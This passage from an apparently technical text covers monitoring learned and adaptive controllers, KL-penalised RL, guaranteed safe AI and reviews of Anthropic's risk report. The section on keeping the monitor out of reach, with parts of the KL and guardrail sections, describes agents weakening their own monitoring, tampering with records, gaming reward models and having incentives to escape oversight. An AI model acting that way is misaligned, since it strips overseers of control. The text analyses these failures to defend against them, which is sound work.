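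The learned controller then makes one full outward push from a deviation of 0.438, which raises the deviation to 1.35 × 0.438 + 0.3 = 0.89. The residual on that step is 0.110, below the test's limit of 0.118, so there is no alarm. But the drifted vehicle can recover only from deviations below 0.857, the point at which growth of 0.35x per step equals the full correction of 0.3. The fallback applies full correction, but the deviation still rises to 0.90. The test raises the alarm only then. The vehicle fails after twelve steps of full correction.

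Data from a system held near its operating point contain little information about its behaviour elsewhere, and good control makes this worse by keeping deviations small. Suppose the controller applies u = −0.6x and a steady crosswind adds 0.02 per step. The drifted vehicle settles at x = 0.08 with a residual of 0.04, which is below the test's limit of 0.046. A vehicle with the original growth factor and a crosswind of 0.04 would settle at the same place with the same residual. Collecting more of this data would not distinguish the two vehicles, although one can recover from much larger deviations than the other.

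*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) found a similar blind spot in four simulated walking robots. A network predicted each robot's next observation, and from step 300 of each run an artificial error in the velocity readings grew by a fixed amount per step. Each combination of robot and detector had a threshold growth rate, below which alarms were rare and above which they were almost certain. A larger prediction network made smaller errors but did not change this threshold, because the main detector measured errors relative to their normal spread. A one-legged robot whose readings drifted by 0.05 per step fell after 25 steps on average, and no detector raised an alarm. This robot is an extreme case, since it also fell in about half of its runs with almost no drift.

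No detector detected an error that followed a sine wave. Hong attributes this to positive and negative deviations cancelling out. But the sine-wave error never exceeded its set amplitude, while an error that grew by that amount at each step ended up 700 times as large, so size may explain much of the difference in detection.

### Deliberate probing

The most direct remedy is to disturb the system on purpose and measure the response. The data must be persistently exciting, as in the section on fitting a model. Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, make this exact by requiring a sum over each time window to stay above a fixed positive level in every direction. If the growth factor and the crosswind are both unknown in the running example, the condition requires

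N · Σx² − (Σx)²

to stay above a positive level over every window of N steps. The expression is zero when x is constant, as in the vehicle that settled at 0.08.

If the engineer pushes that vehicle out to x = 0.4, the residual becomes 0.12, which exceeds the test's limit of 0.11, so the test now detects the drift. The probe is also dangerous, because with the crosswind the drifted vehicle can recover only from deviations below 0.80, and a full outward push from 0.4 would take it to 0.86. The fallback therefore has to control the next step, and it brings the deviation back to 0.26.

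Naveed and colleagues permit a probe only after verifying it. At each planning step, their method computes a cautious backup path and, as candidate probes, several more informative detours that rejoin that path. A detour qualifies if the vehicle stays safe for every parameter value still considered possible and the whole mission stays within a cost budget. The method then picks the detour that should narrow the range of parameters most, with a preference for short ones. They tested it on a simulated quadrotor. The safety check can approve a dangerous detour if the true parameters have already drifted outside the assumed range.

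Probing also worsens control for as long as it continues. *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026) proposes a probing signal that fades as the estimate becomes more certain, but slowly enough for the estimate to reach the true value. This suits a constant parameter, but if the parameter starts to change after the probe has faded, the engineer needs some other indication that probing should resume.

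Many adaptive controllers regulate well without persistent excitation by learning only what the task requires, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) counts as a notable achievement of the field. A monitor therefore cannot use good regulation as evidence that the controller's estimates are right.

### Refitting and limits on change

Engineers can also refit the model on a schedule. A longer recording reduces random error but includes more out-of-date data. With T recorded steps under u = −0.5x, the 95 per cent interval for the growth factor extends about 1.6/√T on either side of the estimate, as in the section on fitting a model. If the factor rises by ρ per step, the estimate also lags behind the present value by about ρT/2. The table gives the sum of this lag and the interval's half-width.

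| Steps in each fit | Total error, drift of 0.001 per step | Total error, drift of 0.0001 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 256 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 1,024 | 0.56 | 0.10 |

At the faster rate, no length of recording brings the error down to the 0.2 that the monitor's bound assumes, even if the engineer refits at every step. The change itself must then be slowed. A developer who controls the training can do this by allowing fewer updates between checks, although the system will then learn more slowly. Changes caused by wear or weather can't be limited in this way.

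A refit also needs a fixed standard of comparison. If an automatic procedure accepts any new estimate within 0.05 of the last one, five refits can take the growth factor from 1.1 to 1.35 without a rejection. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of models that run alongside a physical system, warns that repeatedly resetting a detector's thresholds can delay detection or tie the detector to an outdated reference. Some schemes avoid this by waiting for an operator to label new data as normal, which is awkward when the system has to keep making decisions.

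*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a procedure for updating safety classifiers, which sort harmful from harmless text, and checking each update against a fixed standard. After a drift alarm, engineers label fresh examples, refit the small probes that read the classifier's internal representation, and test the new probes on examples not used in any fit. They deploy the update only if it detects nearly as large a share of harmful items as before the drift and wrongly blocks only slightly more harmless ones. If no update passes within the labelling budget, they retrain the classifier itself.

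The learned controller has less freedom under the new model. With a growth factor of 1.35 and the same error bound, the fallback can hold deviations only up to 0.49, and the monitor has to override the learned controller at 0.10 instead of 0.438. If the engineers keep the old threshold to avoid interruptions, the refit achieves nothing.

### When the controller adapts itself

An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs, so it can respond to drift without waiting for a refit. But the adjustment is a second feedback loop, which can also be unstable.

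Suppose the controller in the running example applies u = −kx and raises k by x² at every step, so that it corrects persistent deviations more strongly. The growth factor stays at 1.1, k starts at 0.6, and a steady crosswind adds 0.03 to the deviation at each step. The deviation never reaches zero, so k keeps rising. Over about 2,900 steps the deviation shrinks from 0.06 to 0.015, and the control appears to be getting better. Then k passes 2.1, the stability limit for the nominal model, and the vehicle starts to swing from side to side. The limit on the correction keeps the swings within 0.33, so the monitor never overrides. The residual stays at 0.03 throughout, because only the controller has changed and the model of the vehicle is still accurate.

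Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that the leading adaptive algorithms of the time had this weakness. In their counterexample, the designer believes that the output y obeys dy/dt = −y + 2u. The real plant has an additional fast response that the model omits. With feedback of strength K, the designer's model is stable for every positive K, and the ideal value is 1. The real loop is stable only if

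229 + 458K < 31 × 259,

which means K must stay below about 17.

The algorithm changes each gain at a rate proportional to the output error multiplied by a measured signal. If a disturbance makes both oscillate at the same frequency, their product usually has a nonzero average, so the gain drifts in one direction. A constant command does not stop this drift, because the controller has a second gain, L, which multiplies the command, and every pair with 2L = 1 + 2K gives the right steady output. In a simulation with a small disturbance at 8 radians per second, the output seemed to settle while K kept growing until the loop became unstable. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output, and the same relation holds for the vehicle with the rising k.

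Rohrs and colleagues found the drift in every algorithm they analysed, and concluded that none was a serious practical alternative to other methods of control. That conclusion applies to the algorithms of 1983. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) shows that projection, which confines the adjustable gains to a fixed range, keeps all signals bounded for a class of unmodelled dynamics, and demonstrates this on the Rohrs counterexample. In the running example, capping k at 1.9 would be enough. Even with adaptation, the engineer needs a bound on the model error to calculate the cap.

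### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, explain that the controller raised its gains until it detected signs of oscillation, then lowered them. This kept the gains as high as stability allowed, and pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the other two.

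On 15 November 1967 the X-15 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, trace the accident to an experiment in a wing-tip pod. The experiment's motor disturbed the aircraft's electrical system a minute after launch. The aircraft slowly turned away from its flight path. From near the top of the climb, Adams struggled with faulty instruments and unreliable controls. Three minutes after the disturbance began, the aircraft was in a spin. It came out of the spin into an inverted dive, and seven seconds later its adaptive control system, the MH-96, began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that.

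Engineers already knew that the MH-96, an adaptive control system, tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that switching off the adaptive system would probably have prevented it. Adaptation removed the last chance to recover from an accident that had already begun. Barshi and colleagues also hold that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had ended the mission when the first malfunctions appeared.

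Dydek and colleagues had earlier reproduced much of the accident sequence by simulating an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated MH-96 failed, but a modern adaptive controller with a stability proof completed the manoeuvre. Their inference that all the flights would have been safe with such a controller is too strong, because the simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre or the pilot's recovery from the spin. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the accident the only one in aerospace flight with loss of crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Without a count of how many such vehicles have flown, this is weak evidence about the failure rate.

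### The KL penalty as an operating region

Training is also a feedback loop. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe weight updates as the slowest loop in a generative model, and point to evidence that small changes to the weights can undo the alignment that training produced. Limiting how far the weights move is therefore a poor way to limit how far behaviour moves. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually penalise changes in the outputs instead. Training maximises

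average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln[ π(y)/π₀(y) ].

Here π(y) is the probability that the model being trained produces output y, and π₀ is the reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and infinite if π can produce an output that π₀ cannot. The reference policy is the operating point, and β determines the size of the region around it that training can reach.

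The best policy under this penalty has π(y) proportional to π₀(y) · exp(reward/β). Korbak et al. (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the reference policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain kind of answer 1 per cent of the time, and that answer earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. The best policy then produces it 2.7 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 60 per cent of the time with β = 0.2.

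The region is necessary because the reward is itself an approximate model. Developers often fit a reward model to human judgements of outputs from the reference policy or similar policies, so it is most reliable for outputs of that kind. Further from the reference policy, training finds outputs that the reward model overrates, just as a planner exploits errors in a dynamics model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which a simple reward stood in for a more complex "real" one. As training moved the policy further from the reference, the real reward rose and then fell, roughly along a parabola.

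A policy with a small KL divergence from the reference policy can still make rare events much more likely. Suppose an outcome has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy. A divergence of 0.1 nats (units based on natural logarithms) over a whole run allows that chance to rise to 1.2 per cent, 1 nat allows 9.5 per cent, and 10 nats allow 76 per cent. These are worst cases, but training searches for whatever raises the reward, so a developer cannot assume that the changes it makes within the permitted divergence will be harmless.

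The region can also be too narrow. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) examines reference policies that learn from an expert and become overconfident. If such a policy's action is a single number, shifting its average by 0.1 produces a KL divergence of 0.5 nats when the variance is 0.01 and 5 nats when it is 0.001. In the paper's tests, a very small variance made training unstable even when the reference policy's average actions were unchanged.

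### When the reference policy is itself a learned model

The penalty is reassuring only if the reference policy can be trusted. For a language model, that policy is usually a network that imitates people. Cohen and colleagues argue that staying close to an imitator does not ensure staying close to the people it imitates. For example, if people never take a certain action, the imitator may still give it a probability of 0.001 because its data cannot rule the action out. The imitator is still an excellent approximation, since the people's divergence from it is only about 0.001. A policy that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

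Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns weight to every computable explanation of its data and gives simpler ones more. If event E has never happened, adding the clause "but after event E, maximise the reward" to any explanation of how people behave leaves its fit to the data unchanged. If the clause takes 20 bits to write, the imitator gives the altered explanation at least about a millionth of the weight of the original. A policy that switches to maximising the reward after E therefore incurs a one-time penalty of at most about 14 nats, however long it then runs. More training data do not reduce this penalty as long as some simple event has yet to occur, and Cohen and colleagues prove that such events run out extraordinarily slowly.

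They also tested the idea on a real network, Mixtral, which served as both the reference policy and a simulated student. The policy in training played a teacher, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a divergence budget of 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, so the student said nothing either. The first few silences used much of the budget, but after them silence was the likely continuation and added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher shifted toward the same behavior but less successfully. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that share of real conversations contains such a teacher. Longer conversations did not weaken the effect, so a developer should limit the divergence over a whole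 run rather than per token.

The experiment supports only part of the argument. It shows that training can steer an imitator into a simple behaviour that people rarely show. That behaviour, silence, is bad teaching but not catastrophic. The experiment does not show that the policies with the highest reward are generally simple, which the theorem requires. The theorem also assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, and no real network is one. But the example of the copied action does not depend on any of these assumptions, and it is enough to show that the penalty cannot be safer than its reference policy.

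Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as the reference. It keeps every explanation that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0, the imitator gives it 0, and any finite penalty rules it out. When the explanations disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. With high probability, the penalty is at least as strict as one based on the people being imitated. This applies a worst-case error bound to behaviour and, as usual with such bounds, leads to more interruptions. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator at scale, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend an ensemble of networks as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible.

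### Keeping the monitor out of reach

All the calculations so far assume that the learned controller can choose u but cannot change the threshold of 0.438, the readings of x or the switch that brings in the fallback. If it could turn the monitor off, it could drive the vehicle from the operating point to failure with six full outward pushes, even on the nominal model. The state would then have to include the monitor's settings, and the safe set would have to exclude every state from which the controller could change them.

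Separate hardware can protect the monitor from a controller that only sends steering commands. A software agent with access to files, credentials or other programs may be able to reach the monitor through its ordinary tools. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had described cases in which its agents weakened their own monitoring. Training can encourage such behaviour without anyone intending it, because a reward for finishing tasks without interruption also rewards any action that prevents interruptions. Cohen and colleagues argue that sufficiently capable systems trained on reward would probably recognise an incentive to escape human oversight if their available actions allowed it.

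Refitting also gives the monitored system a less obvious way to influence the monitor, because the system's own actions generate the data for the next model. A controller that makes only gentle corrections during every recording therefore shapes the monitor, even without access to its code. The engineer can prevent this by having the monitor select the probes and their timing, and by keeping both out of the controller's training data.

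## Testing a monitor and judging a claimed guarantee

Someone deciding whether to accept a monitor usually gets a test report, a theorem or both. They can judge this evidence by asking five questions in order.

| Question | Answer in the running example | An answer that should lead to rejection |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly does the supplier promise? | \|x\| never exceeds 2 | only that false alarms will be rare |
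| Over which region and horizon? | from any start with \|x\| up to 0.9, for all time | ten steps, for a system that runs all year |
| Under which error bound? | at most 0.2\|x\| + 0.03 at each step | none, because the proof uses the nominal model |
| On what evidence for that bound? | 64 recorded steps and an assumption of linearity | the model's low average error |
| With what fallback controller? | full correction of 0.3, available at every step | an engineer who receives an email |

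The order saves work because a buyer who needs to prevent failures can stop reading if the guarantee only limits false alarms. A monitor that never raises an alarm would meet that guarantee. Similarly, a guarantee about a language model's activations doesn't limit how often its text is harmful.

In the running example, the promise, region and error bound make a complete theorem, but the evidence for the bound is weak. The bound of 0.2 comes from a 95 per cent interval, and the data behind it lie close to the operating point. The buyer should ask for recordings at larger deviations, made with a safety driver ready to take over, or for a physical reason why the same straight line should hold there.

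Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, proposes a further check for neural network models. The engineer computes how far the network's output deviates from a straight line between neighbouring data points. A small deviation shows that the network does nothing strange between those points, but the real system still might, for example if there is a kerb between them.

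The question about the fallback also applies when a person does the overriding. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control, which acts before or during operation to prevent failures, from oversight, which may find them only afterwards. Oversight can prevent a failure only if it can trigger some form of control. They also warn that a person's approval of every action may be a formality if the system's designers made no real use of that person's judgement.

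### What a clean test record proves

If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p = 3/n, this is about e⁻³, or 5 per cent. So after n runs without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 1 per cent for 300 runs. If one of the n runs fails, the 95 per cent limit rises to about 4.7/n.

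*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The confidence in that limit is about 63 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the limit is three in a million. Dietterich gives one death in 100 million hours as an acceptable risk for a lorry on a motorway. Demonstrating this with 95 per cent confidence by driving alone would take 300 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a thousand lorries driving continuously. Any software update during that time would make the earlier hours less reliable as evidence.

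The limit also holds only for conditions like those in the test. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once the cars are familiar. Rare conditions may not occur in the test. If a dangerous crosswind blows on one day in a thousand, a 300-day test has a 74 per cent chance of missing it.

Testing the controller and monitor separately takes fewer runs than testing them together. If the learned controller gets into danger in at most one run in 1,000, and the monitor misses at most one danger in 100, together they fail in at most one run in 100,000. Testing that figure directly needs 300,000 runs without a failure. The separate tests need 3,000 runs without danger and 300 dangers that the monitor catches, for a combined confidence of at least 90 per cent. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the monitor catches the dangers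 the controller causes in use as reliably as those in the test. The result could be far too low if, for example, fog confuses a camera that both use. Testers usually have to create the 300 dangers, so the result covers only faults they thought of.

Near misses provide evidence before anyone is hurt, and Dietterich recommends counting them. Some are hard to see in the logs. For example, if a car must stay two metres from pedestrians and a pedestrian jumps out of its way, the log may show that the car kept its distance. Detecting this near miss requires a causal model to estimate what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still. In the running example, every run that the fallback rescued should count as a near miss by the learned controller, even though it ended safely.

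### What an alarm means when danger is rare

Suppose a monitor catches 99 per cent of dangerous steps and raises false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless ones, and one step in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million steps, 100 are dangerous, and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless steps. About 1 per cent of its 10,098 alarms are correct.

The supplier's test may make the alarms look much more reliable than they will be in operation. If half the steps in the test set are dangerous, 99 per cent of the alarms are right, so the buyer needs to know how common danger is in operation. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because in operation a monitor that never raises an alarm is right on 99.99 per cent of steps, compared with 99 per cent for this one.

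With so many false alarms, a person who spends five minutes on each alarm would need about 840 hours to review a million steps, and would probably stop paying attention. A second check with the same error rates, applied only to the alarms, would leave 98 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. This assumes the two checks make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if they use the same sensor or training data.

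### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Tests are even weaker evidence about a system that can recognise when it is being tested, or that faces people who are trying to make it fail. Dalrymple and colleagues note that evaluators examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its precautions within a day. They argue that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to demonstrate safety to at least the standard for aircraft and nuclear plants. They compare AI today with bridge building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of the bridges built collapsed within the decade. Better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

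Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. In the running example, the world model is the dynamics with their error bound, the specification is |x| ≤ 2, and the verifier is the calculation that gives 0.9.

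Each component can be more or less rigorous. A world model might be a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, a causal model fully audited by experts, or an abstraction proved consistent with the laws of physics. A specification can range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of what people want. For the verifier, Dalrymple and colleagues consider test suites and automated attacks too weak. They require at least a method that, after a finite run, bounds how much it has left unchecked.

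The guarantee can also allow for errors in the world model, but someone has to justify an upper bound, ε, on the probability that the model is wrong at each step. A policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 1,000, this lower bound is about 90 per cent over 100 steps and 37 per cent over 1,000.

### A guardrail for when nobody knows the right model

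In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) start from a list of possible theories instead of one world model. Each theory predicts the observations and gives a probability of harm for every proposed action. Each also has a prior weight, which Bayes' rule raises or lowers according to how well the theory predicts the data. The guardrail rejects an action if any still-plausible theory puts the probability of harm above a threshold.

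The guardrail checks the theories for plausibility from most to least likely. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all the likelier ones. Suppose there are three theories about the vehicle, with equal starting weights, and the learned controller proposes an outward push.

| Theory | Weight after the data | Chance that the push causes harm | Kept if α = 0.05 | Kept if α = 0.01 |
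|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal load | 0.90 | 0.1% | yes | yes |
| heavier load | 0.08 | 30% | yes | yes |
| damaged actuator | 0.02 | 90% | no | yes |

The weighted average risk is 4.3 per cent, so a guardrail that compared the average with a 5 per cent threshold would allow the push. The cautious guardrail estimates the risk at 30 per cent with α = 0.05 and 90 per cent with α = 0.01, and rejects the push in both cases.

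Let w be the true theory's prior weight. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail keeps the true theory at every step and so never underestimates the risk. With w = 1/3, the guaranteed probability is just under 85 per cent for α = 0.05 and just under 97 per cent for α = 0.01.

The proof uses the same inequality as the betting test for certificates. Let M be one divided by the true theory's current weight. When the system observes z, Bayes' rule multiplies M by m(z)/p(z), where p(z) is the probability that the true theory gave to z, and m(z) is the weighted average over all the theories. Observations really occur with probability p(z), so the average of this factor is

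Σ p(z) · m(z)/p(z) = Σ m(z) ≤ 1.

M therefore does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that M ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. If M never does, the true theory's weight stays above δw, and so above α. In that case the guardrail always keeps the true theory, because the combined weight of any group of theories is at most 1.

The observations may depend on one another, and the agent's own actions may influence them. If they are instead independent draws from a fixed distribution, the true theory eventually outweighs all the others, and it is enough to use the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations this takes.

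The result depends on strong assumptions. The true theory must be on the list with a positive prior weight, the weights must be exact, and someone must have specified what counts as harm. A long list makes the guardrail very cautious. If the true theory starts with a weight of one in a million, 95 per cent confidence requires α to be below one in 20 million, so the guardrail must account for very far-fetched theories.

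Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions and "exploded" if its reward exceeded a limit. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so 95 per cent confidence required α to be below 0.00005. With α close to zero, as a useful guarantee requires, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but left the agent with little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average risk.

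The risk threshold matters as much as the theories. Even a guardrail that used the true theory often let the agent explode when the threshold allowed a risk of up to 10 per cent per action. If every action carried a 10 per cent risk, the chance of an explosion within the 25 steps of a run would be 93 per cent.

When an agent might tamper with its records, one theory may define harm by what really happened and another by what the records show. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of data can show which is right. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both, and it can reject a first act of tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

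Bengio and colleagues list open problems including how to compute the weights, how to find the most cautious plausible theory quickly, and how to correct for approximation errors, which an agent could learn to exploit.

### Can anyone build and check the world model?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that such proofs concern a simplified picture of the world. For the Perseverance Mars lander, engineers could guarantee that the on-board software matched its design, but not that the spacecraft would land or that no transistor would fail. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people worked directly on specific threats.

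*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the proposal by arguing that a model can be inexact as long as its predictions are true. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough. To show that a virus cannot infect people, the paper suggests checking whether any of its proteins could get it through the membrane of a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it doesn't require simulating a whole body.

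This answers the demand for an exact model, and the error bound in the running example works the same way. But a true bound can still be too wide to leave any safe set. The virus test also assumes that infection requires one of these proteins, a biological claim that the verifier does not check.

The defenders also propose checking the model against observations during operation and switching to a backup when the two diverge. The verifier then only has to show, a step or two ahead, that the backup can still recover. This is the Simplex design again, and drift can still make it fail before any residual exceeds the bound.

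Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI system could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans only if accurate world models were possible. This is a good argument that such models can exist, but one might exist only inside the AI system, where nobody can audit it. It could also be badly wrong about rare events, as the theorem on extracting world models showed.

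The two sides disagree less about scope. The defenders consider the approach unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. They recommend it for power grids, supply chains and secure software, where it could also limit the damage a hostile AI system might do. Dietterich observes that general-purpose AI has no defined operating domain outside narrow applications, so a supplier could not specify the operating region a guarantee covers. The two sides still disagree about whether many narrow guarantees together would give enough protection from a general system.

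They also disagree about how much AI can help. The defenders expect AI assistants to draft models and specifications for people to audit. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but expected modelling and specification to be the hardest parts. AI has since become much better at proving theorems, which helps with verification but does not answer that objection.

These programmes still have to solve the modelling problem for general systems. In November 2025, Manheim and Homewood described "Safeguarded AI", Dalrymple's programme for reliable world models, as work in progress. They said it is impossible to design controls that limit failures if the context changes or nothing limits what the system can do. In September 2026, Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there were no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control,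 and that companies' safety claims were too imprecise to verify or disprove.

### Outside reviewers and Anthropic's risk report

Instead of a guarantee, developers offer assessments such as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). The report covers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It rates severe, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated", but gives no error bound for these verbal judgements. The report also distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which checks actions without delaying them, from measures that can block actions, such as sandboxes (closed environments for running software).

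The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the models covered was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They found that the report fell well short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

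A conclusion that models are safe mainly because they cannot yet do enough damage may not hold for a more capable model, even if the monitoring stays the same. Similarly, a weak steering motor can hide a faulty monitor until someone fits a stronger motor.

The review also shows how much reviewers' conclusions can depend on which evidence they see. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review relatively lightweight. Examples missing from the public version made them think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

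Anthropic also used its right to redact in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It gave METR extensive access but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind them. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one.
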